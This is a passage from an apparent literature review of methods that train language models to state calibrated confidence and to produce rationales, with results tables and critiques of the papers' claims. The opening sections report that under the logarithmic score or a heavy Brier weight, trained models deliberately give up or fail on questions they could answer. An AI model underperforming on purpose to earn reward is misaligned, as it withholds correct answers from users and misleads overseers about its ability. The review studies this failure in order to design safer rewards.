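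One can check for the problem by comparing the rewards for a right and a wrong answer when the model states zero confidence. The right answer earns 1 − *k* and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1. Tan and colleagues prove that this check works for any smooth reward that is highest, on average, when the model states its true success probability. The logarithmic score fails the check because a right answer earns 1 + ln *q*, which has no lower limit as *q* approaches zero. Under this score, the model earns more on average by failing deliberately whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

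Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards and measured accuracy by question difficulty. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of math problems. HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two paragraphs at random. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
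| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier weight reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is the selective pattern that the theory predicts. Although admitting ignorance can be useful, the model stopped attempting many questions that it could have answered correctly.

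The model did not always learn the behaviour that the theory says the reward favours. It solved about one in three hard BigMath problems, so a weight of 2 should have favoured giving up, yet accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath the model gave up on everything. The correctness-only model solved 53% of the easy problems, so some of them must have had a success probability above 0.5, and attempting those still earned more than giving up. The model may have stopped attempting problems early in training, when its success rate was lower, which left it with no right answers to learn from.

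Passing the check doesn't guarantee good training either. Another reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, passes it, but the model trained with this reward got only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems. Tan and colleagues say that training with their safe rewards gives largely similar accuracy to correctness-only training, which is true in the other cases but not this one.

Damani and colleagues had seen the same failure mainly in an artificial task. They asked a model to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options and allowed −1 as an answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every item and was never right. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%. When they removed the reward for correctness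 and kept only the Brier score, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero, although calibration was perfect. Accuracy did not collapse when they applied that reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, not to the answer.

### Ranking confidence instead of matching it

Even a safe weight can reduce accuracy in practice. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the Brier term and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, with no setting that consistently improved both. This is consistent with the proof for RLCR, which identifies the best possible output but not how easily a model learns to produce it. Wang and colleagues suspect that an exact confidence target for each answer is a noisy signal that interferes with learning to reason.

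They propose to reward the ranking of confidences instead, with a method called RLCM:

1. They cut the model's reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, the model has to answer immediately, several times, and they record the share of right answers.
3. A probe, which is a small network attached to the model's internal activations, outputs a confidence for each cut.
4. The added reward is the probe's average confidence at cuts where at least half the answers were right, minus its average at the other cuts.

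Suppose the shares of right answers at four cuts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and the probe outputs confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With the weight of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues use, it adds 0.04 to the reward. The margin would be the same if all four confidences were 0.05 higher, so it can't make them accurate by itself. Their accuracy depends on the probe's training, which targets the share of right answers at each cut.

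Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a 7B model with the same kind of probe to separate the effect of ranking from that of supervising intermediate steps. The table shows their results averaged over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Added reward | Where it applies | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Final answer | 47.5% | 0.247 |
| Margin | Final answer | 43.7% | 0.150 |
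| Brier | Intermediate cuts | 46.4% | 0.112 |
| Margin (RLCM) | Intermediate cuts | 47.1% | 0.084 |

Most of the improvement comes from supervising intermediate cuts, which lowers the ECE of the Brier version by 0.135. Replacing the Brier term with the ranking margin lowers ECE by another 0.028 and recovers some accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also compare RLCM with RLCR on five mathematics benchmarks. RLCM had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, against 61.0% and 0.189 for RLCR. This comparison is less fair because RLCR states its confidence as a number in the text, while RLCM's confidence comes from the probe. The difference in ECE varies with difficulty. RLCR had the lower ECE on MATH-500, the easiest of the five (0.065 against 0.133), but was far more overconfident on the hard AIME 2024 problems (0.243 against 0.061).

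### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR would still reward it for high confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore ask the model for two numbers, a confidence *a* in its answer and a confidence *r* in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty:

- If the answer is right, the penalty is λ₁(*a* − *r*)², so it grows with the difference between the two numbers.
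- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is λ₂*r*², so it grows with the confidence in the reasoning.

For example, suppose both weights are 0.5 and the model outputs *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 if the answer is right and 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18 if it is wrong.

No term in this reward checks whether the reasoning is correct. The penalty depends on the two stated numbers and on whether the answer is right. One can also work out which numbers earn the most. For equal weights λ and a success probability *p*, the best choice is

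*a* = *p* / (1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)) and *r* = *pa*.

With *p* = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, this gives *a* = 0.54 and *r* = 0.32. The reward is therefore highest when the answer confidence is slightly below the true probability, whereas RLCR's optimum is exactly 0.6. This reward doesn't encourage wrong answers, because the best attainable reward still rises with *p*.

A bias towards low confidence can be useful in models that are overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on twelve benchmarks: six of mathematics, three of factual questions and three of other reasoning tasks.

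| Model | Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
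| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every case and was more accurate, most clearly on Llama-8B, where RLCR had reduced accuracy on mathematics by more than seven points. But on the other tasks, its AUROC was the same as RLCR's for two of the three models. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.54, barely better than chance. RL-ARC made that model less overconfident on average but did not improve how well its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

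Testing each penalty separately supports this reading. On the six other tasks, the penalty for wrong answers alone gave Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. The penalty for right answers alone gave 0.21 but raised accuracy from 46.0% to 47.5%. The success of the wrong-answer penalty is odd, because a model could avoid it entirely by always stating a reasoning confidence of 0, without changing its answer confidence. Perhaps stating low confidence in its reasoning makes the model state low confidence in its answer too.

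### Does the text show confidence, or only the number?

Most of these results rely on measures of confidence outside the rationale, so a model could achieve them with reasoning that sounds equally sure of everything. The main results for RLCR and RL-ARC, and those of Tan and colleagues, concern a number that the model writes next to its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues use the agreement between ten samples, and RLCM uses a probe whose output doesn't appear in the text.

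In one of three experiments that examine the rationale more directly, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty and just state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis also seems to help, but the RLCR model had always written one in training, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the rise in its ECE.

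In another experiment, they trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. One group used the output of the correctness-only model, and the other used the output of the RLCR model with the confidence number deleted. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR text, so that text contains usable information about likely errors. With 7 billion parameters, the two groups did about equally well, probably because a larger classifier can find the errors in the solution without help. This is the nearest equivalent to the 2021 confidence indication test, which would instead require the classifier to predict the model's stated confidence, even when that confidence is wrong.

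Damani and colleagues also kept an answer fixed and had the model write several analyses of it. The stated confidence usually varied little between analyses, which they count as a sign of consistency. But it may also have varied little because it depends mainly on the answer and hardly at all on the analysis before it.

Wang and colleagues counted expressions of self-correction, hedging and missing knowledge in the reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems. Correctness-only training greatly reduced self-correction, while RLCM left all three about as frequent as in the original model. Preserving these expressions is a welcome side effect, since RLCM did not reward them, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

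Only Lee and Lee compare a stated confidence with the quality of the reasoning. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, then measured how well the reasoning confidence matched these verdicts. RL-ARC improved this match more than RLCR did, and it also reduced what they call shallow reasoning, which gives the answer little support. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. The judge also assesses whether the reasoning is correct, not whether it influenced the model's answer, and a model can write a correct argument that had no such influence.

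## Do the added objectives improve explanations and accuracy, and are human rationales still needed?

Each of the three objectives improved the property it rewards. In their abstract, Atanasova and colleagues also claim that the rationales agree better with human ones and that the labels are more accurate.

To test these claims, they trained their joint network on human rationales with the base loss, then with each objective added, and finally with all three. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Figures are in bold if they differ from the base loss by more than the sum of the two standard deviations. For example, data consistency raised rationale F1 on FEVER by 0.5 to 94.4, which is in bold because the standard deviations sum to 0.1.

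| Dataset | Training | Label F1 | Rationale F1 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Base loss | 89.3 ± 0.4 | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| FEVER | With data consistency | 89.7 ± 0.5 | **94.4 ± 0.0** | 80.8 ± 0.5 |
| FEVER | With faithfulness | 89.5 ± 0.4 | **93.3 ± 0.2** | **75.4 ± 0.3** |
| FEVER | With confidence indication | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.1 | **78.5 ± 0.9** |
| FEVER | With all three | 89.6 ± 0.1 | **94.3 ± 0.1** | **80.9 ± 0.1** |
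| MultiRC | Base loss | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |
| MultiRC | With data consistency | 71.7 ± 0.6 | **79.4 ± 0.5** | **19.3 ± 0.4** |
| MultiRC | With faithfulness | 71.0 ± 0.4 | **78.6 ± 0.1** | 16.1 ± 0.5 |
| MultiRC | With confidence indication | 70.6 ± 0.7 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 16.5 ± 1.0 |
| MultiRC | With all three | 70.5 ± 1.6 | **79.6 ± 0.7** | **18.8 ± 1.6** |
| Movies | Base loss | 87.4 ± 0.4 | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.6 |
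| Movies | With data consistency | **90.0 ± 0.7** | 74.0 ± 0.8 | 60.8 ± 1.7 |
| Movies | With faithfulness | **89.1 ± 0.6** | 74.9 ± 1.1 | **62.6 ± 1.6** |
| Movies | With confidence indication | **89.9 ± 0.7** | 74.3 ± 1.0 | 60.1 ± 2.6 |
| Movies | With all three | **89.9 ± 0.7** | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 60.3 ± 2.2 |

These are results for BERT-base from 2021, and there is no guarantee that they carry over to later models.

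Of the 36 comparisons with the base loss, 13 show gains larger than the spread and 3 show losses larger than the spread. Exceeding the spread is a lenient test, partly because all three runs use the same test items, so the spread doesn't reflect luck in which items were chosen. That matters most on Movies, where an accuracy of 90% on 200 reviews has a standard error of 2.1 points. The largest gain in label F1 there is 2.6 points, or about five reviews. The most convincing improvement in the table is on MultiRC, where data consistency raised joint accuracy by 3.1 points, or about 150 of the 4,848 items.

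Data consistency was the best objective overall. It gave the highest score in five of the nine pairs of dataset and measure, and didn't lower the score in any of them. The three objectives together scored highest in only two, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Using all three also takes four passes per training item, while data consistency alone takes two, so these results give little reason to use all three. But the three together did avoid the losses on FEVER that faithfulness and confidence indication each caused on their own.

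### Where the written claims differ from the table

Atanasova and colleagues write that data consistency improves rationales by up to 2.5 F1 points, but in their table it raises rationale F1 by 0.5 on FEVER, 1.1 on MultiRC and 0.2 on Movies. Its only gain near 2.5 points is in label F1 on Movies, from 87.4 to 90.0, so they may have taken the number from the wrong column. They also write that data consistency improved rationales the most on every dataset, but on Movies the faithfulness objective improved them more.

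Similarly, they credit the faithfulness objective with better labels on FEVER and MultiRC, but label F1 rose by only 0.2 on FEVER and did not change on MultiRC. They don't mention the gain of 1.7 on Movies.

They also make two smaller errors about the base network. They say that it beats an ordinary BERT classifier by 4.4 points of label F1 on MultiRC, but it leads by 3.7, and the version with data consistency leads by 4.4. They also understate the base network's advantage in joint accuracy over the model of Glockner and colleagues, which they put at up to 9 points on MultiRC and Movies, although it is 15.5 on Movies.

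This changes the size of the main results but not their direction. The largest gain in rationale F1 on any dataset is 1.3 points, although the abstract says the objectives "markedly" improve explanation quality.

### The losses on FEVER

With the faithfulness objective, joint accuracy on FEVER fell from 80.1 to 75.4, or by about 290 of the 6,111 test items. The drop is odd because label F1 rose slightly and rationale F1 fell by only 0.6.

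On FEVER, precision and recall should be almost equal, because the network is supposed to output only its highest-scoring sentence and one sentence is nearly always enough evidence. In the other four versions they differ by 0.2. With faithfulness, precision fell from 94.0 to 92.8 while recall fell only from 93.8 to 93.7, as would be expected if the network sometimes output a second, unnecessary sentence. Extra sentences shouldn't affect joint accuracy if the network only has to find the whole human rationale, but they would if the scoring required an exact match. In that case, the new rationales contained the evidence about as often as before, but some included an unnecessary sentence. This is a guess, and it conflicts with the stated rule of one sentence per item.

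Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that it is ambiguous which sentence to select because a FEVER claim has several acceptable rationales. However, any of them counts as correct in the test, so choosing a different valid sentence would not lower the score.

Confidence indication lowered label F1 on FEVER from 89.3 to 87.9 and joint accuracy from 80.1 to 78.5. The fall in label F1 equals the sum of the two standard deviations, so it just misses the threshold for bold. Label F1 also varied more between runs, with its standard deviation rising from 0.4 to 1.0. This may be because the objective can change the label probability to fit the sentence scores. But the objective raised label F1 on Movies by 2.5 points, so it isn't always harmful.

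### Did better rationales lead to better labels?

Atanasova and colleagues argue that better rationales usually improve the labels because the network predicts the label from the evidence it selects. If so, the versions with the largest gains in rationale F1 should also have the largest gains in label F1. On Movies, however, the faithfulness objective raised rationale F1 the most (1.1) and label F1 the least (1.7), while data consistency raised rationale F1 the least (0.2) and label F1 the most (2.6). On MultiRC, all three objectives together raised rationale F1 by 1.3 but lowered label F1 by 0.5. These results don't support the argument, but the differences are too small to refute it.

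A simpler explanation is that the added objectives act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Atanasova and colleagues suggest this for data consistency. Regularisation would help most when training data is scarce, and Movies has by far the smallest training set. It would also explain why three objectives that reward different things all raised label F1 on Movies by similar amounts.

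The gains on Movies also look less impressive next to the ordinary BERT classifier's label F1 of 90.1. The joint network scored 2.7 points lower with the base loss, and between 89.1 and 90.0 with the added objectives. On FEVER, the best version (89.7) is still slightly below the ordinary classifier (90.2). So on these two datasets the objectives reduced the accuracy lost by producing a rationale, but no version beat the ordinary classifier. On MultiRC the joint network does beat it, but most of that lead was there before any objective was added.

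The rationales improved most clearly on MultiRC, where data consistency raised precision from 78.0 to 79.9 and recall from 78.6 to 79.0. The network therefore improved mainly by leaving out sentences that the annotators hadn't marked, as in the example of Lucy's picture.

### Training without human rationales

All the results so far come from networks trained on human rationales. People have to write or mark these by hand, so it would be useful if the added objectives could replace them. Atanasova and colleagues tested this by removing *L*_E, the loss on the human marks, so that the sentence scores were trained only on the label loss and whichever objectives remained. The table gives rationale F1.

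| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human rationales, base loss | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 0.5 |
| Label loss only | 56.1 ± 0.4 | 34.8 ± 7.6 | 50.0 ± 1.8 |
| Label loss and data consistency | 46.9 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |
| Label loss and faithfulness | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 5.2 | 64.6 ± 0.4 |
| Label loss and confidence indication | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 25.4 ± 3.4 | 60.0 ± 1.6 |
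| Label loss and all three | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 37.4 ± 6.4 | 63.6 ± 0.3 |

Atanasova and colleagues report a drop of up to 47 points on FEVER with data consistency alone. With all three objectives, the drop is 36.6 points on FEVER, 40.9 on MultiRC and 10.2 on Movies.

These scores average the F1 of the selected and the unselected sentences, so an F1 of 57.3 does not mean that the network finds the evidence more than half the time. If a FEVER article has 12 sentences and the network selects one, picking the right one in 20% of cases gives an F1 of 20 for selected sentences and 92.7 for unselected ones, which averages to 56.4. A score of 57.3 would correspond to picking the right sentence about 22% of the time. People marked 20% of the text, so choosing a sentence at random might do almost as well.

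On MultiRC, every version without human rationales scored below 40, which is worse than selecting no sentences. If 17.4% of the sentences belong to the human rationale, a network that never selects any has an F1 of 0 on selected sentences and 90.5 on the rest, for an average of 45.2.

Atanasova and colleagues attribute the low scores to the way BERT mixes information from the whole document into every sentence's vector. Any of these vectors may then be enough to predict the label, in which case training would not push the network to score one sentence above another. The MultiRC results fit this explanation. If all the sentences in a document have the same score, the network selects either all of them or none, depending on whether that score is above the threshold of 0.5. Selecting everything gives an average F1 of about 15 and selecting nothing gives 45, and the reported scores lie between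 the two. A good test would be to use a network that encodes each sentence separately, as the model of Glockner and colleagues does.

The objectives are also partly responsible, because without the loss on human rationales, neither data consistency nor confidence indication keeps the model's rationales relevant.

On Movies, however, the objectives worked quite well. The label loss alone gave a rationale F1 of 50.0, and adding the faithfulness objective raised it to 64.6, closing about 60% of the gap to the supervised network. This may be because a review's label has to be inferred from the review, whereas a FEVER label can often be predicted from the claim alone. Atanasova and colleagues write that the objectives have "a limited effect" without human rationales, but this is truer of FEVER and MultiRC than of Movies.

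The experiment also compares only training with human rationales for every item and training with no human rationales. A later framework, UNIREX, can be used with human rationales for only a few training items.

### A bad rationale, or different reasoning?

A low rationale F1 could mean that a network's rationale is useless, or that it faithfully shows reasoning that differs from a person's. Suppose reviews mentioning a certain director are nearly always negative, and a network has learned to rely on the name. The sentence with the name would then be a faithful rationale, even though no annotator would mark it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that explanations learned without human rationales show what a model has learned, which can include misleading patterns.

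Telling the two cases apart would require measuring sufficiency and completeness for the networks trained without human rationales, but Atanasova and colleagues report these only for the supervised networks. The near-random scores on FEVER suggest that the sentences chosen there reveal little about any reasoning, human or otherwise. A faithful rationale may not even exist. If a network rejects a claim because the claim contains the words "did not", no sentence from the article can show this, but the network still has to output one.

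The version with data consistency alone is an exception. By the same calculation as above, its score of 46.9 on FEVER means it picked the right sentence only about 3% of the time, far less than chance. It must have systematically picked wrong sentences, perhaps by always choosing the same position in the article, which would satisfy the data consistency objective.

Atanasova and colleagues' experiment supports the view that this network needs human rationales to select the sentences people would select. They conclude more broadly that models need human rationales to make "the right predictions for the right reasons", but a network can select those sentences without its labels depending on them, and on FEVER the labels mostly didn't. The experiment also doesn't show whether human rationales improve accuracy, because they report no label F1 for the versions trained without human rationales.

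### Do human rationales contain what a model needs?

Supervised rationale training assumes that people mark the text a model needs to answer. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this by treating human rationales as if a model had produced them. They trained four classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and RoBERTa) on each of six datasets: FEVER, MultiRC, Movies, e-SNLI, a second set of movie reviews (SST) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks (WikiAttack). They then measured the sufficiency of the human rationales on a scale where 1 is best.

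Human rationales often scored poorly on sufficiency and completeness. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four classifiers, but on five of the six datasets the rationales had lower sufficiency for it than for logistic regression or the random forest. With RoBERTa, sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, and completeness, where higher is better, was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Stronger models probably make more use of context that people consider unimportant.

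Their examples show that either the annotator or the model can be at fault. One FEVER claim states that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale contains the release date but not the title, and its sufficiency is 0.005. In another case, a Wikipedia comment contains two insults and the annotator marked only one. The marked insult is fully sufficient, but deleting it barely changes the model's prediction because the other insult is still there. In an e-SNLI item, however, the annotator marked exactly the right words. A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next, which is a contradiction. Sufficiency was still only 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that these words conflict.

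Carton and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, which is what matters if human rationales are used as training data. They trained RoBERTa on full texts, then tested it on full texts and on human rationales alone. They also trained and tested a new model on the rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, accuracy was higher in at least one of the two rationale-only tests than in the full-text test. On MultiRC, accuracy rose when the model saw only the rationale, despite the sufficiency of 0.85. Judged by accuracy, human rationales were good on FEVER, MultiRC and Movies, mixed on e-SNLI, and poor on SST and WikiAttack.

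Human rationales did well on exactly the three datasets used in the 2021 experiments, which is encouraging for that work. But in these tests, a person who knew the correct answer had already found the evidence, whereas a deployed model has to find it alone. The words a person selects can also reveal the label. On e-SNLI, people marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but 16% when the two were unrelated. A model trained on rationales alone could use their length as a clue, and Carton and colleagues think this asymmetry probably contributed to the unusual accuracy results on e-SNLI.

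They also deleted random words from the human rationales, a few more at each step, to see how quickly the scores fell. On Movies, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and completeness quickly, which suggests that the rationales repeat the same evidence. The reverse happened on MultiRC, so the words in a rationale depend on each other, as the design of MultiRC would suggest.

RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency on FEVER kept fluctuating as training continued. Two equally accurate models could therefore get noticeably different sufficiency scores just because one was trained slightly longer.

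### Teaching models to attend to human rationales

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether human rationales make a model more accurate if it learns from them in training but doesn't see them in the test. Their loss resembles the base loss of 2021:

*L* = *L*_task + *L*_attention.

*L*_task is the ordinary loss on the label. *L*_attention is a cross-entropy between the human marks, which are 1 or 0 for each token, and the attention weights in the model's last layer, so it trains the model to attend to the words that people marked.

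They tested this on 14 versions of six datasets, covering argument detection, sentiment, hate speech, e-SNLI and two grammatical or naming tasks. They used four models with 110 to 160 million parameters and trained each three times per task. For every combination, they divided the label F1 with rationales by the label F1 without them, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement. The table counts a gain as consistent if the whole 95% interval for the ratio is above 1.

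| Model | Tasks with a gain (of 14) | Consistent gains | Ratio for arguments on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 0.97 |

Human rationales thus gave a consistent gain in about 10 of the 56 combinations and a consistent loss in six others, where the whole interval was below 1. Kamp and colleagues warn that intervals from three runs should be interpreted cautiously, but in most combinations the rationales made little difference.

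The most impressive result is for BERT on argument detection, where the model has to decide whether a sentence contains an argument on a topic such as the minimum wage. When the test topics were also in the training data, BERT had an F1 of 80.8, and rationales raised it by only 1%. When the test topics were new, its F1 was 69.2 without rationales and about 79 with them. The human rationales apparently trained it to rely more on the form of an argument and less on the vocabulary of particular topics. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics with rationales than without, so this benefit may be specific to BERT. Atanasova and colleagues tested only BERT, so their results also warrant caution.

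The largest relative gain in the experiment was for ModernBERT on hate speech, when the rationales included every word that at least one annotator had marked. Its F1 rose from 49.9 to about 61, a ratio of 1.22. But BERT reached 66.0 on the same task without any rationales. Kamp and colleagues tuned their settings only lightly, so the rationales may have made up for poor training.

They had also expected rationales with good sufficiency to help most in training, but the results didn't support this. The models tended to be right on items with poor sufficiency, where the correct label had a much higher probability given the full text than given the rationale alone. This is partly due to how sufficiency is calculated. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.2 on the rationale, the difference is 0.7. With only two labels, any difference above 0.5 requires a probability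 above 0.5 on the full text, so the model must be right. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about human rationales than it seems to be, but it does confirm that sufficiency is a poor guide to which of them are worth training on.

### Highlights or more documents?

Even if human rationales help, the time people spend marking them might be better spent on something else. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using pathology reports from American cancer registries. The task is to predict where in the body the cancer started, from 69 possible sites. Specialists had highlighted the text that supports the diagnosis, usually a short phrase. The average rationale has 14 words and covers 4% of its report.

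The researchers used Clinical Longformer, a Transformer for long medical texts, both in its basic version and with an added layer that attends to phrases. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 rationales, each as a separate short training item with its own label, or the same number of additional reports. They also trained models on rationales alone and on reports from which they had deleted the rationales. Results are percentages, and F1 is the average over the 69 sites.

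| Training data | Basic: accuracy | F1 | Phrase layer: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| Reports and rationales | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |
| Rationales only | 80.1 | 43.7 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Reports without their rationales | 88.1 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 57.9 |

Adding almost a hundred thousand rationales raised accuracy by 0.3 points for the basic model and 0.4 points with the phrase layer. Adding as many reports raised it by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Metzner and colleagues conclude that people who want accuracy should label more documents instead of highlighting the ones they have. This is convincing for the basic model. With the phrase layer, the extra reports raised accuracy by only 0.4 points more than the rationales did, and F1 by 0.8 points more, and the 95% intervals overlap.

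The comparison matches the number of items, but an average report contains over 40 times as many words as an average rationale, so the extra reports gave the models far more to learn from. The comparison also leaves out annotation effort. A specialist has to read a report to label it, and marking the decisive phrase at the same time adds little work. Metzner and colleagues agree that collecting the label and the rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort.

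In the last row of the table, the text that specialists considered decisive was deleted from every training report. This lowered the basic model's accuracy by 0.4 points and did not change the accuracy of the model with the phrase layer. The rest of a report evidently contains enough evidence to predict the site, through either repeated findings or incidental clues. Average F1 fell more, by 1.4 and 1.8 points respectively, so the rationales seem to matter more for rare sites.

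Adding small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 was 52.1 with no rationales, 55.4 with 500 for each of ten common sites, and 43.2 with 1,000 for each. Keeping only the rationales with high sufficiency didn't reliably help. With the full set, removing the least sufficient rationales raised the basic model's F1 from 57.1 to 58.6, but a stricter threshold raised it only to 58.0. With the phrase layer, the stricter threshold was worse than no filter.

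These results may also depend on how the registries collected the rationales. Specialists highlighted text only when they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice, so the rationales come from reports that the system had misjudged. Metzner and colleagues call this sampling bias a major limitation. They also added the rationales as separate items, whereas Atanasova and colleagues train the network to recognise the marked sentences. In preliminary tests, Metzner and colleagues tried two methods closer to that, using the highlights as labels for individual words or as targets for attention, but both did worse than adding separate items.

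Training on rationales affected which words the models attended to. On 2,446 test reports, the model trained on both reports and rationales had the most overlap between the highlighted words and the words with the highest attention weights. Training on additional reports produced a similar overlap for attention to single words, but rationales produced more overlap for attention to phrases. A doctor might find such a model's highlights more convincing, but this is a gain in plausibility, not necessarily in faithfulness. Models trained on reports without any of the highlighted text were nearly as accurate, so the labels may not depend much on the words that these models attend to.

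## What happens when the objectives are weighted against one another?

The loss on human marks and a faithfulness loss can require opposite changes to the same network. If the annotators left sentence S18 out of the Bernardo rationale but the network relies on it, the loss on human marks lowers the sentence's score while a faithfulness loss raises it. The result depends on how large each loss is, so adding them without weights, as Atanasova and colleagues did, still prioritizes some objectives over others.

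Let *p* be the score of S18, and let the two losses be *p*² and (1 − *p*)². Their sum is smallest at *p* = 0.5. If the researchers measure the second loss in a way that makes it four times as large, the sum becomes *p*² + 4(1 − *p*)², which is smallest at *p* = 0.8, although nobody decided that faithfulness matters four times as much. A weight of 0.25 on the second loss would bring the score back to 0.5, but choosing that weight also sets a priority.

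Losses can easily differ in scale. For example, a loss summed over the 15 sentences of an average MultiRC document is 15 times as large as the same loss averaged over them.

### Changing the model to fit its rationale

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, give each objective its own weight. Their framework has a task model, which predicts the label, and an extractor, which scores every token. The training loss is

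*L* = *L*_task + α_f *L*_faith + α_p *L*_plaus.

*L*_task is the usual loss on the label, and *L*_plaus compares the token scores with the human marks. *L*_faith combines a completeness loss and a sufficiency loss, each with its own weight. The rationale is the *k*% of tokens with the highest scores. Chan and colleagues average the faithfulness losses over rationales of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text.

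Suppose the task model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.4 without the rationale. The cross-entropy rises from 0.105 to 0.916, an increase of 0.811. The completeness loss is a margin minus this increase, so with a margin of 1 it is 0.189. This loss can't fall below zero, which stops the model from lowering its total loss indefinitely by doing ever worse without the rationale. If the probability is 0.8 on the rationale alone, the cross-entropy is 0.118 higher than on the full text, and adding a margin of 0.1 gives a sufficiency loss of 0.218.

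Unlike the 2021 reward, these losses reflect changes in probability even when the label stays the same. They also use the correct label instead of the predicted one, because predictions keep changing during training. So on items the model gets wrong, they don't train the rationale to contain whatever caused the mistake.

Selecting the top *k*% of tokens is not differentiable, so by default the faithfulness loss trains only the task model, and the extractor learns only from human marks. UNIREX therefore changes the model to fit the rationale, the reverse of Atanasova and colleagues' 2021 method. This separation is strict if the task model and the extractor have separate encoders. If they share one, every loss affects the shared parameters, and training for faithfulness can also alter the token scores.

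Chan and colleagues tested both designs on five datasets with BigBird-Base, a Transformer for long texts. The table shows results for the version with separate encoders, trained on human rationales both with and without the faithfulness losses. The scores follow *ERASER*, so higher completeness and lower sufficiency are better. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and label F1 for the others.

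| Dataset | Completeness: without | With | Sufficiency: without | With | Task score: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 | 0.319 | 0.255 | 0.167 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
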